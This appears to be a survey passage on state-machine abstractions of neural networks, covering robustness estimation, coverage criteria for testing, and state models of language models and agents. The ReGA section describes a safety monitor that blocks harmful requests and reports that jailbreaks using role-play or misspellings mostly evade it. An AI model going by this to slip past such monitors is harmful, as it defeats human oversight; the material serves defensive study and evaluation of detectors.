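In Du and colleagues' example, a network reads "i really like that movie" and outputs 1 (positive) after "that". The word may stay as it is or become "this" or "the", each with probability 1/3. The output stays 1 with "this" but changes to 0 with "the", so the robustness at this word is 2/3.

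Measuring robustness this way for every word of every new input would require many runs of the network. Marble instead measures it in advance on the training data and stores the results in a Markov decision process, which resembles a Markov chain but has separate transition probabilities for each kind of input. From one abstract state in the example, the words "the", "that" and "this" lead to one next state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. Each pair of abstract state and word group also has a label giving the average robustness of the corresponding concrete states. For a new sentence, Marble follows the sentence's trace and looks up the labels.

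An average is only useful if the states behind it are alike, so Marble checks this and splits states where necessary. Suppose an abstract state contains three concrete states. In two of them, replacing the word gives outputs 0 and 1 with probabilities (1/3, 2/3), and in the other with probabilities (2/3, 1/3). The average is (4/9, 5/9), and the mean squared distance from it is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{81} + \frac{2}{81} + \frac{8}{81}\right) = \frac{4}{81} \approx 0.049.$$

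If the developer allows an error of at most 1/27, about 0.037, this error is too large. Marble then separates the two similar states from the third and fits a boundary between the two groups in the space of hidden states. Each group now has an error of zero. Marble starts with all states in one group and repeats this step until every group is within the limit. It therefore groups states by how the network behaves, whereas DeepStellar uses equal intervals regardless of behaviour.

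Du and colleagues tested Marble on six networks that classified news titles, toxic comments or film reviews. For news titles, it took 0.03 seconds per input on average. POPQORN, an earlier method that calculates guaranteed bounds on robustness, took 52.8 minutes per input and finished only 42 sentences before the time limit. The researchers then attacked those 42 sentences by replacing a single word with a random synonym:

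| How the attacker chose the word | Share of attacks that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| Least robust according to Marble | 20.1% |
| Least robust according to POPQORN | 14.9% |
| At random | 11.7% |
| Most robust according to POPQORN | 10.0% |
| Most robust according to Marble | 4.2% |

Marble separated fragile words from robust ones better than POPQORN did, and it also beat random choice on the other two datasets. However, 42 sentences is a small sample, and the attack suited Marble, which had learned from replacing words with synonyms, whereas POPQORN assumes continuous changes to the input. POPQORN also provides guarantees, which are stronger than Marble's estimates. Marble's experiments estimated robustness only at *t* = 0, immediately after the changed word, but a sentence classifier gives its final answer after the last word.

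They also show how much behaviour a model built from training data can miss. In the settings the paper lists, Marble's model lacked between 33% and 45% of the transitions in new news titles, compared with 17% to 25% for film reviews and 8% to 14% for toxic comments. Models with fewer states missed less but estimated robustness somewhat less accurately. These percentages do not apply directly to DeepStellar, which uses a different grouping, but it depends on the training data in the same way.

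### DeepSeer: linking states to words

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) makes states meaningful to a developer who wants to know why a network misread a sentence. For each state, it lists the words and phrases the network was reading when it entered that state. It also replaces DeepStellar's grid, which has no cell for hidden states outside the recorded range and quickly grows too large to draw. DeepSeer reduces the hidden states to 20 dimensions and groups them into 40 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which assigns each hidden state to its most probable cluster.

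In a network trained to detect toxic comments, for example, state 39 was associated with "stupid" and "idiot". DeepSeer obtains a provisional prediction after every word by passing the hidden state at that point to the output layer, instead of only the hidden state after the last word. In state 39, the provisional prediction was negative 39,948 times and positive 5,046 times. DeepSeer colours each word by its provisional prediction, so a developer can see where in a sentence the prediction changes. It also lists sequences of states that occur only in misclassified training examples. For the toxicity network, some of these sequences corresponded to runs of punctuation such as "!!!" and "???".

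Unlike DeepStellar's chain, DeepSeer's state model can predict outputs, so Wang and colleagues could compare its predictions with the network's. On test data, the predictions matched for 99.88% of toxic comments, 97.04% of questions from the website Quora, and 85.59% of news articles, which had four possible topics. The figure for toxic comments is less impressive than it looks, because about 92% of the training comments were in the positive class, and a model that always answered "positive" would probably have agreed with the network most of the time.

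Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeer with LIME in a study with 28 graduate students, 14 for each tool. Participants spent up to 30 minutes exploring a network that classified either questions or news articles, then had 10 minutes to explain five of its mistakes.

| | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Mistakes reasonably explained, out of five | 4.3 | 1.9 |
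| Words correctly blamed for mistakes, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for mistakes, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |

Some DeepSeer users found faults that a list of word weights cannot show. One noticed that "football" had correctly led the network to predict sports, but that "UK" then moved it to a state associated with world news, where it stayed. Five DeepSeer users and two LIME users noticed that the network tended to lose earlier information as it processed more text.

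The comparison favoured DeepSeer because two of the researchers decided which explanations were right by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data, and DeepSeer shows users much of the same information. LIME is also not designed to describe a whole network, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They could not get two older tools for recurrent networks to run, so nobody knows whether DeepSeer would have beaten a more similar tool. The study also did not test whether the participants' proposed repairs would have worked.

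It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the abstract states. All 14 DeepSeer users found the provisional predictions useful, while 11 found the state diagram useful and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. Provisional predictions require only the hidden states and the output layer, so a developer could get them without a state model.

Readable labels can also lead people to conclusions that the data do not support. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary developer, Alice, who investigates an insulting comment that the toxicity network classified as positive. The prediction changed at the word "quarters". Alice finds that 27 of the 28 training comments containing this word are positive, and concludes that the network has learned a spurious link between "quarters" and the positive class. But 92% of all training comments are positive, so a random 28 would include about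 26 positive ones. Alice could test her idea by replacing "quarters" with another word and running the network again.

DeepSeer, like DeepStellar, requires a network that updates its hidden state after every word. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can process all the words of an input at once, so Wang and colleagues suggest treating the output of each layer as a state instead. Later systems, including Song and colleagues' LUNA, have applied state models to language models.

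## Coverage: measuring how much of a network's behaviour a test set exercises

DeepStellar's Markov chain is useful for testing as well as for detecting adversarial examples. It records which hidden states a network usually passes through, so an engineer can check which of them a set of tests has reached. Programmers call this kind of measurement coverage and have long applied it to ordinary code.

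### Code coverage and why it carries over badly

The simplest version is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. If every message used to test the hand-written spam rule comes from a known sender, the line that moves messages to the junk folder never runs, and a bug in it stays hidden. A coverage tool marks that line as not run, so the tester can see what kind of message to add. Low coverage reliably points to untested code, but high coverage does not prove a program correct, because a line can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks.

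A neural network has no such branches, since it runs much the same arithmetic on every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code every time, so a tester who relied on line coverage would have stopped after those ten.

### Neuron coverage

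Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines the outputs of earlier units into a single number, its activation. A test set *T* covers a neuron if at least one input pushes its activation above a threshold *t*. Neuron coverage is the share of all neurons *N* that the tests cover:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{\bigl|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\bigr|}{|N|}.$$

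Suppose a tiny network has one layer of five neurons. The table gives each neuron's activation for two test images, A and B, and the range of its activations on the training data.

| Neuron | Range in training | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, image A covers only neuron 1. Image B adds neurons 2 and 4, so together the two images cover 60% of the neurons. They cover 100% with a threshold of 0.25 and 40% with a threshold of 0.8, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester also gives the threshold. Neuron 3 never exceeded 0.4 in training, so realistic images may never cover it at a threshold of 0.5.

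On the 15 real networks, the ten random inputs that ran all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. For three large image classifiers, they covered between 0.3% and 1.5%. Pei and colleagues also found that which neurons activate depends on the kind of input. In a network of 268 neurons that reads handwritten digits, an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

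To explain why low coverage is dangerous, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network might misclassify a clown as a car, and ordinary test images would never reveal this because few faces have red noses. Their measure would not necessarily reveal it either, because a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together.

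DeepXplore, their system, also generates new tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task and an input that all of them assign to the same class *c*. It then changes the input step by step to increase

$$\sum_{i \ne j} F_i(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *i* gives to class *c*, *j* is one network picked at random, and *f<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of a neuron that no test has covered yet. The first two terms push network *j* to disagree with the others, and the last one raises coverage. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The system restricts the changes to plausible ones, such as making a photograph lighter or darker. In one case, a steering network that correctly turned left on a road scene turned right, into the guardrail,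 when the picture was slightly darker.

DeepXplore found thousands of such disagreements, but neuron coverage did not increase their number. Pei and colleagues ran it on 2,000 images of digits, three times with the coverage term and three times without, and the term lowered the number of disagreements each time, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that the disagreements found with the term were more diverse, because the average distance between a generated image and its original rose, in the same run from 237.9 to 283.3. That distance measures how much the images changed, so it does not show whether they exposed different faults.

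### Finer criteria

A threshold divides a neuron's behaviour into only two parts, on and off. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed a finer set of criteria called DeepGauge. Most of them compare a neuron's activation with its range during training. The table shows these criteria applied to the two images above.

| Criterion | What it counts | Result for images A and B |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections | 7 of 10 for *k* = 2 |
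| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons that exceed their training maximum | 1 of 5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Activations above the training maximum or below the minimum | one above, none below |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test | 2 of 5 for *k* = 1 |
| Top-*k* neuron patterns | Different combinations of most active neurons | 2 for *k* = 1 |

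The multisection criterion measures how much of a neuron's normal range the tests exercise, while the boundary criteria measure whether the tests push the neuron beyond that range. In the example, only neuron 4 leaves its normal range, when image B raises it to 0.9. Several test generators target these criteria. *RobOT* (2021) describes two of them: DeepHunter, which mutates randomly selected inputs, and ADAPT, which changes its strategy as it runs.

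Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much a network's activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data, rather than counting parts of the network. One variant estimates how improbable the input's activations are given those recorded on the training data, and another measures the distance between the two. Surprise coverage then measures how much of the range from familiar to surprising a test set covers. Because surprise adequacy gives each input a score, a developer with 10,000 unlabelled images can pick out the most unfamiliar ones to label.

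### Coverage of states and transitions

For a recurrent network, the order of activations matters too. *DeepCruiser* also notes that there is no fixed set of neurons to count, because the unrolled network grows with the input. Du and colleagues therefore defined DeepStellar's five coverage criteria on the abstract states and transitions of its Markov chain.

Let *Ŝ<sub>M</sub>* be the abstract states that the network visited on the training data and *Ŝ<sub>T</sub>* those it visits on the tests. Basic state coverage is the share of the training states that the tests reach. Weighted state coverage gives each state *ŝ* a weight *w*(*ŝ*), by default its share of all the states recorded in training:

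$$\text{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}, \qquad \text{WSCov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}.$$

Tests can also drive the network into cells of the grid that it never visited in training. Let *B<sub>n</sub>* be the set of unvisited cells that lie at most *n* grid steps from a visited one. The *n*-step boundary coverage is the share of these that the tests reach:

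$$n\text{-SBCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap B_n|}{|B_n|}.$$

Basic and weighted transition coverage follow the same pattern, with *δ̂<sub>M</sub>* and *δ̂<sub>T</sub>* for the abstract transitions that occur in training and in the tests:

$$\text{BTCov} = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}, \qquad \text{WTCov} = \frac{\sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') \in \hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}{\sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') \in \hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}.$$

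The chain used earlier to illustrate DeepStellar has four states and six transitions: one from *ŝ*<sub>0</sub>, four equally likely ones from *ŝ*<sub>1</sub>, and one from *ŝ*<sub>3</sub> back to itself. A test that visits *ŝ*<sub>0</sub>, *ŝ*<sub>1</sub> and *ŝ*<sub>2</sub> covers 75% of the states but two of the six transitions, or 33%. By default, each transition's weight is its probability in the chain. The weights add up to 3, and the two covered transitions contribute 1.25, so the weighted transition coverage is 42%.

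This default oddly gives the full weight of 1 to the only transition out of a state that the network almost never visits, because a transition's probability depends only on what else can happen from the same state. Du and colleagues also tried inverted weights, which favour rare states and transitions. A tester might prefer these, since ordinary tests soon cover the common states and transitions.

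### Generating tests with DeepStellar

DeepStellar uses these criteria to search for inputs that the network gets wrong. It keeps a queue of inputs, which at first contains only correctly classified images called seeds, and repeats the following steps:

1. It takes an image from the queue and applies a randomly chosen change, such as rotating it, adjusting the contrast or adding noise. This produces several altered copies, called mutants.
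2. It runs the network on each mutant and records the trace.
3. If the network misclassifies the mutant, the program stores it as a failure.
4. If the network classifies the mutant correctly and its trace raises coverage, the mutant joins the queue, so that later rounds can alter it further.

The program discards all other mutants. It can detect failures without new labels if we assume that a slightly rotated 7 is still a 7. The number of failures it reports is only as reliable as that assumption.

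Du and colleagues compared four ways of running this search on both of their digit networks. The first kept mutants that reached new states, and the second kept those that used new transitions. The third, random testing, used no coverage, and the fourth, an earlier tool called DeepTest, used neuron coverage on the unrolled network. Each started from the same 100 images and ran for six hours, and the researchers averaged the results of five repetitions.

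| Guidance | State coverage, LSTM | Transition coverage, LSTM | Failures, LSTM | Failures, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| New transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 | 35,228 |
| None (random testing) | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| Neuron coverage (DeepTest) | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 | 244 |

Coverage guidance helped the search, though by very different amounts. State guidance found about 40 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. But the coverage a method reached did not predict how many failures it found. Transition guidance matched state guidance on state coverage and exceeded it on transition coverage (96.4% against 53.4%), but found fewer than half as many failures. Random testing also reached higher transition coverage than state guidance, but found fewer failures than every other method except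 DeepTest.

One possible reason is that the LSTM's chain has far more transitions (6,186) than states (632). A mutant that barely differs from its seed may still use a new transition, so transition guidance may fill its queue with near-copies, while a mutant has to change the network's behaviour more to reach a new state. The experiment cannot confirm this. It also counts failing images rather than faults, and many of the 876 failures that state guidance found on average per seed on the LSTM may have had the same cause. Pei and colleagues warned against judging image tests by such counts, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more.

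### Whether coverage tracks faults

*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective, and cites earlier doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests. Adding any new inputs to a test set tends to raise coverage, whether or not the network gets them wrong. This weakens the usual evidence for a coverage criterion, which is that coverage rises when someone adds adversarial examples.

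For the older speech recogniser, Du and colleagues started with 100 ordinary recordings and added 1,100 more, which were either slightly altered copies or adversarial examples.

| Recordings | State coverage, coarse chain | State coverage, fine chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 67.9% | 13.7% |
| With slightly altered copies | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| With adversarial examples | 74.1% | 35.4% |

On the coarse chain (*k* = 3, *m* = 10), the altered copies raised state coverage slightly more than the adversarial examples did. On the fine chain (*k* = 6, *m* = 10), the adversarial examples raised it more, but the altered copies still produced over half that increase. A developer who saw only the adversarial result would conclude that the criterion detects errors, even though much of the rise came from adding recordings.

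Supporters of coverage have responded with new criteria. Neural coverage, or NLC, adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons in a layer, so it is high when the tests produce widely varying activity. Causal coverage treats the network as a graph and measures the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal that one neuron influences the next. It comes closer to testing how the network computes its answer, but takes much longer to calculate.

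### Coverage for language models

Most of these measurements take a lot of storage or computing time on language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts. By their estimate, these prompts amounted to 0.0002% of the training data. They therefore ruled out surprise adequacy and criteria that need each neuron's range over the whole training set, such as *k*-multisection coverage. They also left out causal coverage, which took hundreds of times as long to run as neuron coverage. With the remaining criteria, they found clear differences in coverage between ordinary prompts and prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

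In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. They used models small enough to adapt to single tasks, such as classifying news or film reviews. The models included BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The training sets were small enough that they could include the criteria based on ranges. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. Both versions had small changes to letters or words, but the changes left the prediction the same in one and made the model fail in the other. If a criterion detects errors, the failing versions should raise coverage much more than the harmless ones.

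The failing texts raised coverage barely more than the harmless ones. In models built like Llama-2, the harmless texts raised strong neuron activation coverage by 21.8 percentage points and the failing texts raised it by 22.6. Across all the criteria and types of model, the average difference was less than half a percentage point. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues tested, so the criteria are sensitive to errors, but far too weakly for a developer to treat a rise in coverage as a sign of them. NLC showed no significant difference in any comparison, and it often fell when tests were added, because texts close to the average reduce the variance. Causal coverage, which Ren and colleagues made practical by measuring only three layers, performed best, rising significantly more for errors in every type of model, though by at most half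 a percentage point.

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with an equally large set made by repeatedly altering a small sample. For BERT, strong neuron activation coverage was 49.8% for the varied set and 32.4% for the repetitive one. The balance of classes mattered as well:

| Test set for BERT | Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 |
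|---|---|
| 2,500 texts from one class | 59.0% |
| 5,000 texts from the same class | 67.5% |
| 2,500 texts from each of two classes | 83.0% |

Across all models and criteria, coverage ranked such sets in the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. These differences are large, but Ren and colleagues built the sets to be very unequal. It is less clear whether coverage could distinguish two carefully assembled test sets that a developer might reasonably use.

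They also repeated the kind of search that DeepStellar had performed. From 1,000 seed texts, each method generated 10,000 mutants by substituting synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The share of mutants that caused a failure was:

| Guidance | Failures among 10,000 mutants |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
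| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 |

Mutation guided by the combined criteria found 29% more failures than random mutation, a small gain compared with those in the DeepStellar experiment. Even this may overstate the benefit, because Ren and colleagues gave every method the same number of mutants, whereas Du and colleagues gave every method six hours. Ren and colleagues report that the combined guidance took about 265 seconds, but they give no time for random mutation, which does not have to calculate coverage. Random mutation might have found as many failures in the same time by producing more mutants.

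Ren and colleagues may also have hidden some differences by averaging each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text before measuring coverage. A neuron's strong reaction to a single word in a long review would then hardly show. Their results are strong evidence against using these criteria in this form to find errors in language models, but they leave open whether measuring coverage token by token would work better.

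### What a coverage figure tells a developer

Low coverage shows that the tests are too few or too alike. A developer who can label only 500 more messages could choose the ones that raise coverage most. An explanation of a single prediction cannot show that a whole kind of input is missing from the test set.

High coverage is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that parts of the network were active, not that the answers were right. The standard test set of 10,000 files covered 100% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' detectors of malicious PDF files, but the detectors still misclassified about 4% of those files. For each detector, DeepXplore then found between 789 and 1,253 new inputs on which that detector disagreed with the others.

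Coverage also does not measure whether a network reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons. Testing the newsgroup classifier on more held-out posts could have raised its neuron coverage without exposing its reliance on message headers, because the headers led it to the correct answer.

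## State models for language models and agents

DeepStellar and the systems that followed it relied on the fact that a recurrent network keeps all its information about earlier words in one hidden state, which makes a Markov chain over hidden states a natural way to simplify the network. Today's language models are transformers, which pass no such state from word to word. Their layers use a mechanism called self-attention to draw directly on the values they computed for every earlier word, so the latest hidden state alone does not determine what happens next.

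Building a state model of a transformer therefore requires choosing which internal values to treat as its state. Even Llama-7b, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers with 4,096 values each, or 131,072 values for a single token. The output is also harder to judge. Most of the recurrent networks in earlier studies returned one label per input, while a language model generates a text in which each token depends on those before it, and whether an answer is true depends on the whole text.

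### LUNA: giving each state a score

LUNA, a system that Song and colleagues built, treats the outputs of a language model's layers at one token as a concrete state, and the sequence of states across the text as a trace. It reduces the number of dimensions in each state with PCA, then groups the states using either a grid or clustering. The grid is like DeepStellar's and covers 3 to 10 dimensions. Clustering keeps 512 to 2,048 dimensions, far too many for a grid, and sorts the states into 200 to 600 clusters.

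The next choice is between an ordinary Markov chain and a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model assumes that a further set of unobserved states produces the abstract states, and a fitting algorithm searches for the probabilities that make the recorded traces most likely. For every task, the five best settings all used the simpler, ordinary Markov chain. Song and colleagues suspect that the hidden Markov model did worse because it groups the states a second time.

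LUNA then ties each abstract state to a quality the developer cares about, which DeepStellar did not do. For truthfulness, a judge first marks each of the model's answers as true or false. Every concrete state *s* receives the truth value θ(*s*) of the answer it came from, and LUNA averages these values within each abstract state. The score of a new answer is the average over the *n* abstract states in its trace:

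$$\hat\theta(\hat{s}) = \frac{1}{|\hat{s}|}\sum_{s \in \hat{s}} \theta(s), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\theta(\hat{s}_i).$$

In one example, a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air. The state at the word "denser" had a value of 0.01 and the whole answer scored 0.04, so LUNA flagged it. Song and colleagues interpret the low value as showing where the model went wrong. This interpretation calls for caution because training gives every token in a false answer the same label, including the harmless ones. For adversarial and unusual inputs, LUNA scores the transitions between states instead and treats a trace with many rare transitions as suspect.

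Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations of settings on three open models and seven datasets, which took more than 6,300 hours of processor time. The datasets covered film-review sentences rewritten in another style, adversarial texts, questions that invite false answers, programming problems and summaries of code. For each task, they checked which settings produced significantly different transition probabilities for normal and abnormal cases, and calculated AUROC statistics only for those settings.

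| What LUNA had to detect | Model | Settings that passed the check | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in an unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| Sentences in an unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 63% | 85% |
| Adversarial texts | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 59% | 83% |
| Adversarial texts | Llama2-7b | 51% | 62% | 80% |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 67% | 71% |
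| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Faulty programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 69% | 90% |
| Faulty programs (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 67% | 73% |
| Poor code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 66% | 70% |
| Poor code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 70% | 74% |

The AUROC of 83% for adversarial attacks, which the paper's introduction highlights, comes from the best setting on one model. The average on the same task was 59%, not far above guessing, and that average excludes about half of the settings. The 90% for faulty programs is also the best of many attempts, on a dataset of only 164 problems.

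No setting did well on every task. Grids worked best for adversarial texts and clusters for HumanEval. AUROC correlated strongly (0.81 to 1.00) with how well the average in each abstract state matched the individual labels behind it. Song and colleagues suggest using such measures to choose a setting. But these measures need labels too, so a developer must already have examples of the failure that LUNA is supposed to detect.

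### ReGA: choosing the relevant directions first

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, attribute LUNA's weakness to its generality. A model's hidden states contain information about grammar, topic, style and much else, and most of it has no bearing on whether a request is harmful. ReGA narrows the hidden states to a few directions related to safety before it builds the chain. A direction here is a weighted combination of hidden values. The procedure has five steps:

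1. ReGA takes 256 safe requests and 64 harmful ones, each with and without a reply.
2. It records the hidden states in the middle layer and uses PCA to find the eight directions in which they vary most.
3. It sorts the states into 32 clusters along these directions. The safety score of a cluster is the share of texts ending in it that are safe.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities from the safe texts only, so a rare transition suggests that a text is unlike the safe ones.
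5. For a new text, it adds the safety scores of the last three states and the probabilities of the two transitions between them. If the total falls below a threshold, it blocks the text.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the last five states instead of three. For a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the first three of these states fell in a cluster with a safety score of 0.92 and the other two in a cluster with a score of 0.12, which adds up to 3.0. The four transitions between them had probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00, which add another 1.8. The total of 4.8 was below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA blocked the request. A request for tips on staying healthy scored 6.5.

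On six models with about 7 billion parameters each, ReGA separated harmful from safe requests with an average AUROC of 97.5%, or 98.5% when it also used the replies. For requests alone, the AUROC fell to 92.0% with only the state scores and 86.5% with only the transitions, so the order of states added useful information. On another dataset, HarmBench, ReGA caught 81% of the harmful requests, while a general-purpose chain modelled on LUNA caught 21%.

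These AUROC values come from testing ReGA on new requests from the same two collections it learned from. The safe and harmful collections differ in wording and topic as well as in harmfulness, so ReGA might have learned partly to tell them apart by wording and topic. On other datasets, it caught 87% of harmful inputs and wrongly blocked about 3% of ordinary ones, which suggests that it learned more than those differences.

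Disguised requests, known as jailbreaks, were much harder to catch. They use methods such as role-play or deliberate misspellings to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. ReGA caught 35% of them on average, and 27% with a threshold chosen to avoid blocking safe requests. On WildJailbreak, a collection of more elaborate disguises, it caught 14% and 9% respectively. Wei and colleagues describe this as useful protection, but an attacker has good reason to use the disguises that work best.

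It is also unclear how much the Markov chain contributes to ReGA's performance. A small neural network that classified the same hidden states without a chain caught 56% of the HarmBench requests. It let through 99% of ordinary conversations, compared with 97% for ReGA. Wei and colleagues compared the two at fixed thresholds, so a more lenient threshold for the network may explain some of the gap in detecting HarmBench requests.

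### Testing recovered states against known ones

A high detection score does not show that a language model works by moving between the states in its state model, because any grouping that separates good cases from bad ones will score well. Nobody knows the true states of a language model, if it has any, so researchers cannot check the grouping against them.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) got around this by training small transformers on artificial data from a hidden Markov model with four known states. At each step, the hidden Markov model emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. From state 1, for example, it stays with probability 0.7, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. The transformer receives only the symbols and learns to predict the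 next one.

The experiment had three versions, which differed in how much a symbol revealed about the state. State 1 emitted its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. The transition probabilities were the same in all three. X trained five two-layer transformers for each version, until their predictions were almost as good as possible.

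X then sorted the hidden states from one layer into four clusters, used labelled data to match each cluster to a true state, and counted the transitions between clusters on new sequences. If *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the true probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and *T̂<sub>ij</sub>* is the recovered one, the error is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} T_{ij}\,\ln\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat{T}_{ij}},$$

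which is zero if the two match exactly. For comparison, X repeated the procedure on transformers with no training and on shuffled state labels.

| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Effect of swapping in a different state | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
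| Gain from knowing the current state | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| Further gain from knowing the previous state | 0.011 | 0.005 | none |

In the easy version, the recovered transitions are not evidence of anything the model learned. They were better than those from shuffled labels, but an untrained transformer did almost as well, because the symbols and the network's structure already provided the transitions. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where it lowered the error by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, the trained transformer did no better than shuffled or random labels.

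The swaps tested whether the transformer's output depends on the recovered states. X replaced the hidden state at one position with a hidden state from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. If the output depends on the clusters, a replacement from the same cluster should change the prediction little, and one from a different cluster should change it more. The difference between these two effects (fourth row of the table) was large in the easy version and about a hundred times smaller in the hard one.

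X also replaced a hidden state with the average of a cluster and compared the resulting prediction with the symbol probabilities of the matching true state. In the easy version, the correct average cut the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the correct and wrong averages gave almost the same error (0.0223 and 0.0228).

The last two rows of the table show how well the recovered states predict one another. In a first-order Markov chain, knowing the previous state as well as the current one should not improve predictions of the next state. It improved them slightly in the easy and medium versions. In the hard version, even the current state was almost useless for predicting the next one.

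X concludes that these results do not support describing a transformer's whole computation as a first-order Markov chain. The recovered states leave out some relevant history, and in the easy version their transitions do not depend on training. In the hard version, the transformers predicted symbols almost as well as possible, although X could not recover four usable states from them. A transformer can therefore predict a process with discrete states without having matching discrete states of its own. These transformers may instead represent the probabilities of the four states on a continuous scale.

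The experiments covered one layer of very small models, and X gave the clustering method the number of states to find, which nobody could supply for a commercial language model. A developer could still run two of the checks on larger systems, by building the same state model from an untrained network and by swapping hidden states within and between clusters. LUNA and ReGA can be useful detectors without passing these checks, but a developer would need such evidence before treating their states as steps in the model's reasoning.

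### State models of what agents do

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, and it usually leaves records of its actions. Researchers can build a state model from these records without access to the language model's weights. The states then have readable names, such as "search" or "edit".

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each message in a run to a short label, usually the name of the tool the agent used. It arranges the labelled runs in a tree and then merges all points that follow the same action, which leaves a starting state and one state for each kind of action. For example, if a coding agent's run is "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, with arrows to "edit" and "execute" and an arrow back from "edit". The method drops any transition that occurred only once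 across all the runs, unless it is the only one leaving its state.

On twelve public datasets of agents that fix software, browse the web, operate a desktop or serve customers, the automata had between 7 and 43 states. Each took about a tenth of a second or less to build. They could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs and rejected at least 99.9% of real runs with their actions shuffled. They were worse at detecting a missing step, and on one dataset they accepted 39% of runs with one action deleted.

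Each state records only the last action, so the automaton is in effect a table of which action tends to follow which. Knowing the current state still makes the next action much easier to predict. Cho and colleagues measured the uncertainty about an agent's next action in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Across five datasets, the uncertainty averaged 2.44 bits given only how common each action was, and 0.93 bits given the current state as well.

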